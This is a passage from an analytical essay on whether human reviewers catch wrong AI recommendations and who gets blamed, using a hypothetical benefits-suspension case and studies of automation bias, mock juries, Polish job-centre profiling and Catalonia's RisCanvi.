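Accuracy can also conflict with recognition. Suppose that officers deciding alone would be wrong in 8% of suspensions, compared with the model's 5%. Over 4,800 suspensions, insisting on human decisions would wrongly cost another 144 people their income each month. Many claimants would probably rather keep their income than have a person decide. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer it. She wants the public to decide which cases need protection, and expects them to involve liberty, health and relationships.

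Suspending a benefit might fall on either side of that line, depending on whether the claimant has savings. But the agency could let the model clear cases automatically, since claimants whose payments continue are unlikely to mind that no human considered their cases. It could then require a person to decide every suspension, explain it to the claimant and sign the decision.

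## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

If the agency had a person decide every suspension, Ana would be safer only if that person noticed when the model was wrong. Researchers have tested how often people notice by giving them recommendations that the researchers know are wrong. People usually miss many of the mistakes, and sometimes they do worse than they would without a recommendation.

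### Students in simulated cockpits, and radiologists

In *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA, Linda Skitka described an experiment in which 80 students watched gauges and a map during simulated flights. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong action for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

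Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, or about 65%, although the gauges or the map in front of them contradicted the aid. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it.

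These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its recommendations were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Telling the officer in version B that the model makes mistakes may therefore achieve little, because people can know this and still not check.

Experienced reviewers catch more wrong recommendations than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, accuracy fell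 from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures compare accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how accurate the radiologists would have been without any.

A later experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that the most experienced readers are unaffected by the AI's errors.

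### Caseworkers, chatbot users and doctors

The experiment most like the benefits agency's case is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who had about four years' experience on average, and asked each one 45 multiple-choice questions about eligibility for food stamps. Thirty-one caseworkers answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer beside every question. The researchers wrote these suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy for each caseworker, from 53% to 100%.

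Caseworkers working alone got 49% of the questions right. They got 57% right with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) and 76% right with the most accurate (at least 96%). So even poor advice helped on average. But on easy questions, the ones caseworkers did best on alone, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. They also rejected many correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, they got only 65% right when every suggestion was correct, compared with 22% alone.

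Wrong answers to the easy questions are the most troubling for someone deciding whom to blame, because many of the caseworkers who gave them would probably have answered correctly if they had never seen the suggestion. A caseworker who gets a hard question wrong, by contrast, may not know the rule. However, these caseworkers help people apply for benefits and do not decide claims, and nobody lost money when they got an answer wrong.

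In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third of them worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the tempting answer on about half the puzzles. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. When they consulted it on a puzzle where it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time.

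Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Volitionists would therefore find it harder to blame them, because people who become more confident are less likely to realise that they ought to check.

Training does not seem to be enough for reviewers to catch wrong recommendations. The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those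 offered error-free recommendations. The trial had no group without AI. The averages cover all six cases, so the difference on the three with errors was probably larger. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the physicians assigned flawed recommendations never saw them.

The wrong recommendations in these experiments all got a fact or an answer wrong. Discrimination may be harder to catch. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The participants followed the recommendations in 55% of cases and were no more likely to reject those from the discriminatory AI. A high number of overrides is therefore not enough to show that an agency's reviewers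 are doing their job.

Reviewers can sometimes improve on an algorithm's recommendations. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which child protection workers received an algorithm's predictions while deciding which reports to investigate. The workers did not follow the predictions mechanically, but they shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, and hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. Grimon and Mills calculated that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. The trial is better evidence about practice than any of the laboratory studies because the decisions were real, but it measured whether children were safer, not how many of the algorithm's mistakes the workers caught.

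### Attempts to improve review

Reviewers might catch more wrong recommendations if they are told that they will have to answer for their decisions. Wilkins's thesis on accountability in work with automation reports that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in 2000. The students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people.

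Putting the officer's name on every approval may therefore do little to make her check. It could even make her check less if her manager mainly asks how many files she has closed, since she would then be accountable for speed.

Explanations have also had disappointing results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers who ran a similar experiment, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds.

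The agency could also ask officers to decide before they see the score. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions this way. They recorded an answer, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited from medical texts, and could change their own. The model was wrong on about 14% of such questions. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones.

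In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A citation can be about the right disease without proving the answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

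For the agency, the equivalent of a citation might be a note beside Ana's score, such as "income rose by 60% in June". The note would be true and relevant but would not show that she had committed fraud. An officer who had already decided that Ana was entitled to her money might still reverse that decision because of the note.

It is also unclear how much it helps reviewers to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Chanda and colleagues did not test a group that saw the model's answer first. *AI Consilium* reports that a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, and that both improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants also decided before seeing the AI's feedback, but their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points when the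 AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students.

Warnings about individual cases have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. If the agency copied this by training three more models on the same past cases, all of them would probably treat an irregular income as a sign of fraud, and Ana's traffic light would support the suspension.

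The clearest improvement came from combining payment with feedback. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had not become more suspicious of everything. The experiment did not test payment and feedback separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

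The officer in version B gets almost no feedback. If she wrongly approves a suspension, she finds out only if the claimant complains and somebody passes the complaint on to her. The agency could practically provide the kind of feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants by mixing invented files with known answers in with the real ones and telling her how she did. None of the experiments above tested planted errors.

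Lower caseloads may not be enough to make reviewers question wrong recommendations. Shaw and Nave also gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Working without the chatbot, these people got 32.6% right, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Extra time seems to have made people better at solving the puzzles without making them more willing to question the chatbot. An officer still needs enough time to open the file and find the payslip. But if the agency gave her thirty minutes a file and changed nothing else, she might still spend them looking for reasons to agree with the score.

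### How many wrong suspensions would get past the officer

The table applies the rates from some of these experiments to the agency's 240 wrong recommendations a month.

| People in the experiment | Wrong recommendations they rejected | Wrong suspensions stopped | Wrong suspensions signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users without payment or feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 20% | 48 | 192 |
| Students with a flight aid (Skitka) | 35% | 83 | 157 |
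| Chatbot users with payment and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 42% | 102 | 138 |
| Physicians who had already reached the right answer (Chanda and colleagues) | 65% | 155 | 85 |

The agency's officers probably would not match any of these rates closely. Participants in the experiments solved puzzles, flew simulated aircraft or answered exam questions, and no claimant went without money when they were wrong. Real stakes might make an officer more careful, as payment may have done for Shaw and Nave's participants, but they could also make her less willing to override a recommendation if her supervisor dislikes overrides. The physicians' rate also makes their performance look better than it was, because it excludes every case in which they did not know the answer to begin with.

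The error rates in the experiments were also far higher than the agency's 5%. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the flight aid failed on 12 of 100 events. People probably look less hard for mistakes when they rarely meet them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* offers some support for this. Radiologists who read a set of mammograms with unusually many cancers found more of the cancers, and raised more false alarms, than the radiologists who had assessed the same women in routine screening. Officers at the agency may likewise catch fewer mistakes than people did in the laboratory.

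Review can also look more effective than it is when the AI rarely makes mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists worked with an AI that made its own natural mistakes. Only 0.2% of all observations involved harm from adopting an AI error. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but the figure includes observations where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure what share of the AI's mistakes the pathologists caught.

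If the officer catches a quarter of the wrong recommendations, which is within the range in the table, she stops 60 wrong suspensions a month and signs 180. If she rejects nothing else, 4,740 suspensions go ahead and 3.8% of them are wrong, compared with 5% without her review. Her signature is therefore only slight evidence that a suspension is right.

Officers will also reject some correct recommendations, which the earlier estimate did not include. It put the harm prevented by full review at £240,000 a month and the cost at £96,000, a net benefit of £144,000. If each missed fraud costs £1,000, wrongly rejecting 144 of the 4,560 correct recommendations, or about 3%, would cancel that benefit. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected 7.3% of the correct answers they consulted. At that rate, officers would let about 333 fraudulent claims continue, which would cost more than the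 60 wrong suspensions they stopped. People who see a chatbot fail half the time have good reason to distrust it, so the agency's officers might wrongly reject a much smaller share. But a manager needs to know how often officers reject both wrong and correct recommendations before she can claim that review is worth having.

### Blame for one of the 180

Ana's suspension is one of the 180 that the officer signed. Her signature tells us little about whether she was careless. Suppose that a careful officer catches 25% of mistakes, a careless one catches 5%, and half of all officers are careless. If all we know is that an officer approved one wrong suspension, the chance that she is careless rises only from 50% to 56%, because careful officers also miss most mistakes. If careful officers caught 90% of mistakes, the same approval would raise the chance that she is careless to about 90%.

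The officer's record over a month is much better evidence than Ana's case alone. In that time, a careful officer would stop about 60 wrong suspensions and a careless one about 12, which is too large a difference to be luck. Ana's case would count for more if the officer had seen the payslips.

The officer's lawyer should not rely too heavily on the average, however, because a detection rate measures what people did, which may be less than what they could have done. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them but often followed the aid anyway, and doing so was not careful just because most of them did it. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they had feedback and a small reward, so the participants without them accepted many mistakes that similar people could catch. If an agency gave an officer feedback and a good reason to be accurate, and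 she still approved whatever she saw, the low average among officers elsewhere would be a poor excuse.

But the officer's manager controls her workload and whether she gets feedback. A manager who knows that officers catch a quarter of the mistakes can expect about 180 people to lose money they are entitled to next month, each through a decision an officer has signed. By the manager's own ratio, that is £720,000 of harm. The manager's defence has to be that she did what she reasonably could to raise the catch rate or reduce the number of mistakes that reached the officers. She cannot defend herself by saying that she relied on them to catch mistakes, because she knew they would miss three out of four.

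A manager who has never measured how often officers reject wrong recommendations is not in a much better position, because the rate is easy to measure. If she planted 100 invented files in which suspension would be wrong, and the officers rejected the recommendation in 25 of them, she would know that the true rate was probably between about 17% and 34%. Reviewing the files would cost only £2,000. If she told claimants that an officer checks every suspension, without having tested whether the checks work, she should have known that claimants had little reason to rely on that assurance.

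## Experiments on whom people hold responsible

If a newspaper reported Ana's case, many readers would blame either the model that recommended the suspension or the officer who approved it. The officer would have her own view of how far she was responsible. Researchers have tested both kinds of judgement, usually by describing an accident or a bad decision and asking people to rate those involved.

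### How reviewers judge themselves

In the drone study, *Don't blame me*, 274 people each watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. In every video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from.

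In the first nine flights, the AI never greyed out the right action. On the tenth, the researchers made every action lead to a crash, even those that looked sensible, so that every participant would have a crash to judge. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the differences among those three groups were not significant. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so participants with several actions had no more control over it than those with one. They presumably felt more responsible because they thought they had a choice.

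An agency could therefore make its officers feel responsible by adding options to their screens, even options that have no effect. The researchers warn that designers may be tempted to do this. They argue that oversight based on such pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible, and should not satisfy laws requiring human oversight.

Participants offered only one action could still refuse it, but people in all the groups refused every action offered in fewer than 2% of decisions. The researchers suggest that refusing was a pseudo-choice, since it could not get the drone out of trouble. But the officer in version B can keep Ana's payment going by refusing. If the officer feels as the participants with one action did, she will feel less responsible than she is.

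Participants with one action also made better decisions on the first nine flights, while cutting the choice from six actions to two made no measurable difference. The researchers therefore question whether the law should require a human overseer when the technology improves safety only by leaving that person nothing to decide. But their simulated AI was always right on those nine flights. A real one would sometimes grey out the only safe action, and someone would then need the power to choose it anyway.

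The participants were not experienced overseers, and no real drone crashed. Feeling responsible may also do little to make people act. In a study described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, people said they accepted responsibility when using a self-driving car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

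### How observers divide responsibility between a person and an AI

Observers also seem to hold a reviewer less responsible when she has less to decide. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave each of 300 adults one of three accounts of a legal decision that went wrong because it underweighted mitigating information. Participants rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were on a scale from 1 to 7.

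| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation and gave reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly looked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

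The last account resembles version B and the middle one resembles version C, so the results give some reason to doubt that the public would make the officer in version B a moral crumple zone. But Liu and Li told their participants exactly how little the reviewer did. Ana's newspaper might report only that an officer approved the suspension, and its readers could easily assume that the officer had studied the file.

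The AI's role, the reviewer's authority and her chance to intervene all changed together from one account to the next, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Participants may have cared only about whether the reviewer could reject the recommendation, or they might have held her less responsible whenever the AI did most of the work, even if she had plenty of time and full authority to refuse. Liu and Li could have tested this with a fourth account, in which the AI did most of the analysis but the reviewer could still examine the evidence and reject the result.

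The difference matters to an agency considering a move from version B to version C without changing its model. If the public assigns responsibility based on authority, it will hold the agency's officers more responsible after the move. If it goes by the AI's role, the move may not change how it sees them.

Participants also rated how much control the reviewer had, and this rating fell from 5.07 to 3.32. Liu and Li acknowledge that the drop may reflect only careful reading, because the accounts had just told participants how much control she had. The ratings therefore don't establish that participants held her less responsible because they thought she had less control.

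The responsibility score has a similar weakness, because it averages answers about legal responsibility, accountability, blame, the duty to prevent errors and responsibility for confirming the recommendation. A reviewer can deserve less blame and still owe a full explanation, and an average hides this. All participants were aged 18 to 35 and had no expertise in legal decisions. Liu and Li began with 318 candidates and cannot say why 18 dropped out, or whether those 18 had read an account before they did.

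In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked whether people would treat AI differently from an ordinary warning device. In their main study, 746 people read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching from the right. The driver's AI assistant was either switched off or giving advice, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Some participants read that the cars crashed and others that they did not. Everyone rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant on a scale from −100 to 100. Whether the advice came by voice or vibration did not affect the ratings.

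When there was a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower if the assistant was on than if it was off, and the assistant's 47 points higher. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. When there was no crash, they gave the two roughly equal credit. The assistant's rating was 86 points higher when a crash was avoided than when one happened, while the driver's hardly changed. If people judge the agency in the same way, they may credit the model with the fraud it finds and mainly blame the officer for what happened to Ana.

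A second study, with 194 people, described a crash involving a warning system without AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with a device only if it has AI. The device ratings support this, since the ordinary system was rated no more responsible when it was on. The driver ratings support it less strongly, because drivers with the ordinary system on were rated 17 points less responsible than drivers with it off. The confidence interval for this difference excludes zero and overlaps with the one for the 28-point drop, so any working warning system might reduce a driver's perceived responsibility somewhat.

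None of these studies measured how responsible people held the organisation that used the system. Liu and Li's participants could rate only the reviewer and the AI, so some may have assigned the AI responsibility that they would otherwise have assigned to a manager. The drone study offers some support for this, because its participants could also rate the developer and held it about as responsible as the AI. The difference matters to Ana because a manager, unlike the model, can explain the suspension and repay her.

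### Following wrong advice and overriding right advice

Most of the evidence on which mistakes get a reviewer into more trouble comes from mock-jury experiments, in which people read about a harmed patient and judge the doctor. These experiments have mostly found that people blame doctors more for overriding correct AI advice than for following wrong advice.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. They judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI had detected it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the same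 team found mock jurors less likely to hold a radiologist liable for a missed brain bleed if the AI had missed it too than if the AI had detected it, although the patient was harmed in both cases.

A good argument for judging these cases differently is that an AI flag gives the radiologist evidence she would not otherwise have had, and a careful person would look again. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Suppose that 20 scans in every 1,000 show a bleed and the AI flags 18 of those 20. If it also flags 10% of the healthy scans, it produces 98 false alarms, and a flagged scan has only about a 16% chance of showing a bleed. If it flags 1% of the healthy scans, the chance is about 65%. Dismissing a flag is much more serious at the lower false-alarm rate, although a 16% chance of a bleed would still justify a careful second look.

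Jurors who do not know the false-alarm rate may assume that the AI is nearly always right. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling participants the AI's error rates made them judge radiologists who had disagreed with it less harshly. An overall error rate might not help an officer at the agency, because jurors who learned that 95% of the model's recommendations are right would probably judge her more harshly for wrongly overriding one. To help her, they would need to know that 60% of the model's recommendations to suspend seasonal workers are wrong.

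The latest experiment on radiologists, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how the radiologist worked. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain scan an AI correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, so the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he or she read it both before and after seeing the result.

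Of the participants told that the radiologist read the scan once, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told that the radiologist read it twice. The mistake and the harm were the same in both cases, but the radiologist who read the scan twice put in more effort and formed an independent opinion first. The experiment cannot show which of these differences influenced the participants. If it was the independent opinion, an officer who records her view of a file before looking at the score would have some protection when she overrides the model. That protection would be limited, since more than half the participants sided with the patient even when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

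Other experiments concern medical treatment. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited 2,000 people in the United States in March 2020. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study there and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves. Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer whose condition worsened because of the chemotherapy dose her doctor chose. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

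| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

US laypeople rated a doctor 0.42 points higher for following the AI's advice, whichever dose it recommended, and another 0.29 points higher for giving the standard dose. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose got neither increase and received the lowest rating. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, participants in all three groups judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally, because the doctor had to go against either the AI or normal practice.

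These differences are modest. Even the lowest average is above the middle of the scale, so participants leaned towards thinking that a careful doctor could have made any of the four decisions. When the doctor rejected the AI's advice, the patient was harmed by what the doctor did instead, but the advice was not stated to be correct. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the radiology experiments about overriding correct advice.

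### How an officer might try to avoid blame

Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, describes the incentive in Penn State's account: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects radiologists to respond by accepting doubtful flags, which would put patients through unnecessary tests and the anxiety they cause. At the agency, accepting a doubtful flag means suspending someone's income.

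Suppose an officer wants only to keep her own blame as low as possible. The calculation behind the agency's threshold then applies to her, with blame in place of harm. Let B_A be the blame she expects for approving a wrong suspension, and B_O the blame for overriding a right one. She will override only when *q*, the probability that the claimant is entitled to the money, is above

*q*\* = B_O / (B_O + B_A).

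If she expects equal blame for both mistakes, she will override only when she thinks the claimant is probably entitled. If she expects one and a half times as much blame for overriding a right recommendation as for following a wrong one, *q*\* rises to 0.6. But the agency's threshold of 0.8 implies that she should override whenever *q* is above 0.2. For her own threshold to be that low, she would have to expect four times as much blame for wrongly suspending a claimant as for wrongly continuing a payment.

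An officer who thinks there is an even chance that Ana is entitled to her money should therefore let the payment continue. But even a conscientious officer may suspend it to protect herself if she believes her supervisor will judge her as the mock jurors judged the radiologists.

This incentive could be weaker at the agency than in a hospital, or even reversed. In the radiology cases, a patient suffered brain damage whichever mistake the radiologist made. At the agency, a wrong approval takes away Ana's income, while a wrong override costs the agency £1,000 and harms no particular person. People might well be angrier about Ana. She is also likely to complain, whereas a claimant who keeps money she obtained by fraud will not, so an officer's wrong overrides may never be discovered unless the agency looks for them.

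A manager can find out whether officers have more reason to approve or to override by asking what they expect to happen to them after each kind of mistake. If they are more afraid of overriding, she can tell their supervisors to count wrong approvals as heavily as the threshold implies. She is in a poor position to blame officers for approving too often if the way she judges them gave them a reason to.

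### Whether the blame is deserved

These experiments don't show that an officer would deserve the blame she expects. Participants in the drone study felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented, so they were mistaken about their own control. Mock jurors became more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates, which suggests that they had been harsher partly because they were mistaken about the AI. Participants in the study by Longin and colleagues held an AI assistant responsible for a car crash even though they described it as a tool, and we would have to accept that a tool can be responsible if popular opinion settled the question.

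However, one could argue that opinion partly settles who is responsible. The knowledge condition includes what a person "should have known". We learn how much a radiologist or a benefits officer should know largely from what their peers and the public expect of them, since no fact of nature fixes it. And if Peter Strawson was right that our practices of blaming determine who is responsible, then studies of how people blame are also evidence about who is responsible.

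Negligence law gives this argument some support. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that in the United States lay jurors usually decide whether a doctor's care was reasonable. Their judgments therefore help determine what reasonable care is, as well as predicting where liability will fall. If most careful radiologists began reading scans both before and after seeing the AI's result, a radiologist who read them only once might count as careless, although her own habits had not changed.

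But customary practice can be bad. Tacconelli and colleagues also report that in both countries the standard has moved away from what doctors customarily do and towards what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances. That change makes sense only if a whole profession can be careless. If every benefits agency gave its officers two minutes to review each file, that would be customary, but claimants would still have a legitimate complaint.

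It is also unclear whose practice should set the standard. German physicians rated the doctor who accepted the AI's nonstandard dose 6.07 for reasonableness, while German laypeople rated the same doctor 4.80. Physicians know more about chemotherapy but may also sympathise with a colleague who is being sued, while patients have more to lose. Someone who says that practice fixes the standard has to choose between these groups or combine them, and needs a basis other than practice for doing so.

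Rating someone's blame on a questionnaire is also only a small part of blaming them. In ordinary life, people often ask the person they blame what happened, and they may withdraw the accusation if she has a good excuse. Participants in these studies could not question the reviewer, the driver or the doctor.

Philosophers also rely on judgements about cases, so it would be a mistake to ignore their judgements for that reason. Kiener's argument depends on our agreeing that the lorry driver owes the parents an answer, and Himmelreich's depends on our blaming a killer who lets a machine choose his victim. The main difference is that philosophers tell us every fact they think matters and then change one at a time. Liu and Li's results fit the control condition, since people held the reviewer less responsible when she had less power over the decision. The results would support that condition more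 strongly if only her power had changed.

Judgements about Ana's officer would be more informative if the people making them knew about the two minutes per file, the 240 files a day, the error rate for seasonal workers and what would have happened to the officer if she had refused. They should also be able to blame the manager. If they still blamed the officer after learning all this, she could not defend herself just by saying that the public had misunderstood her job.

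## What deployed systems and official inquiries show about review

Unlike most people in the experiments, reviewers at work can hurt someone by approving a wrong recommendation. Some of their employers count how often they change the computer's recommendations. In several European public services, reviewers change very few, but it is much harder to tell from the counts whether they should have changed more.

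### Job centres, prisons and police stations

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, by adding up points for 24 pieces of information such as age, disability and the person's main obstacle to finding work. People in the second profile could apply for most kinds of help. About a third of the unemployed were in the third profile, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that job centres had little to offer them. A clerk could refuse any profile the program proposed.

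Delobelle, Scott and colleagues report in *Time to Question if We Should* that clerks accepted 99.4% of the profiles, even when they knew a profile was wrong. A later count found more corrections, but still fewer than 4%. According to AlgorithmWatch, most clerks lacked the time to consider each case and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The software recorded every override and prompted clerks for a justification only when they disagreed with a profile. The same one-sided rule seemed likely to discourage the officers in version B.

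Job centres accepted the profiles even though many were dissatisfied with the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. A manager who saw only the 99.4% acceptance rate could easily have concluded that her staff were satisfied with profiling.

The log also missed some of what clerks did. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes clerks who treated the computer as the decision-maker, others who used the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and others who adjusted it to match what the unemployed person expected. A clerk could change the profile by choosing different answers during the interview. The program then produced the profile she wanted, and the log recorded that she had agreed with it.

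Automation bias explains only some of this behaviour. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, groups the influences on clerks under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A clerk who knowingly accepted a wrong profile cannot plead ignorance. Her excuse has to be that she had no time to change it or would have suffered for doing so, and other people set those conditions.

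In Catalonia, prison staff use a program called RisCanvi to estimate how likely an inmate is to reoffend or break the terms of leave, among other risks. The estimates inform decisions about leave and parole. About a hundred "validators" decide whether the program's risk level fits the information that other staff have entered. A senior official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' level matched the program's in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

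Validators can agree with 95% of a program's ratings even when it misses everyone it is meant to identify. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, reports that the program's short screening version gave a high-risk rating to none of the inmates who went on to break the terms of their sentence, and to 3.63% of those who did not. Only about 0.5% of inmates commit such a breach, so we would expect about 50 in 10,000 assessments. The screening would miss all 50 and wrongly flag about 361 other people, yet it would still be right in 9,589 cases, or 96%. A validator who agreed with every rating would be right just as often but would also miss all 50.

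The longer version of the program, which uses 43 risk factors, identified 44% of the inmates who committed a breach and wrongly flagged 24% of those who did not. It gave a low or medium rating to 72% of the people who later committed a violent offence. The audit looked only at the program's ratings, and prison staff give many inmates the longer assessment when the screening finds some other risk. The audit attributes the low detection rates partly to thresholds chosen to avoid false alarms.

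None of this shows that the validators were careless, since they could not have known what would happen. The researcher Carlos Castillo Ocaranza reports that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If it is as accurate as they are, validators may have little reason to change its ratings. But if experts working alone would be stricter, we would expect validators to raise a fair number of ratings. They agree with the program 95% of the time, so some of them are probably deferring to it.

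AlgorithmWatch reports that it would be very difficult for an inmate to appeal against a RisCanvi result, because judges regard the prison administration as having made the decision. The validator's approval therefore makes the administration answerable for the rating, but also makes it harder to question how the program arrived at that rating.

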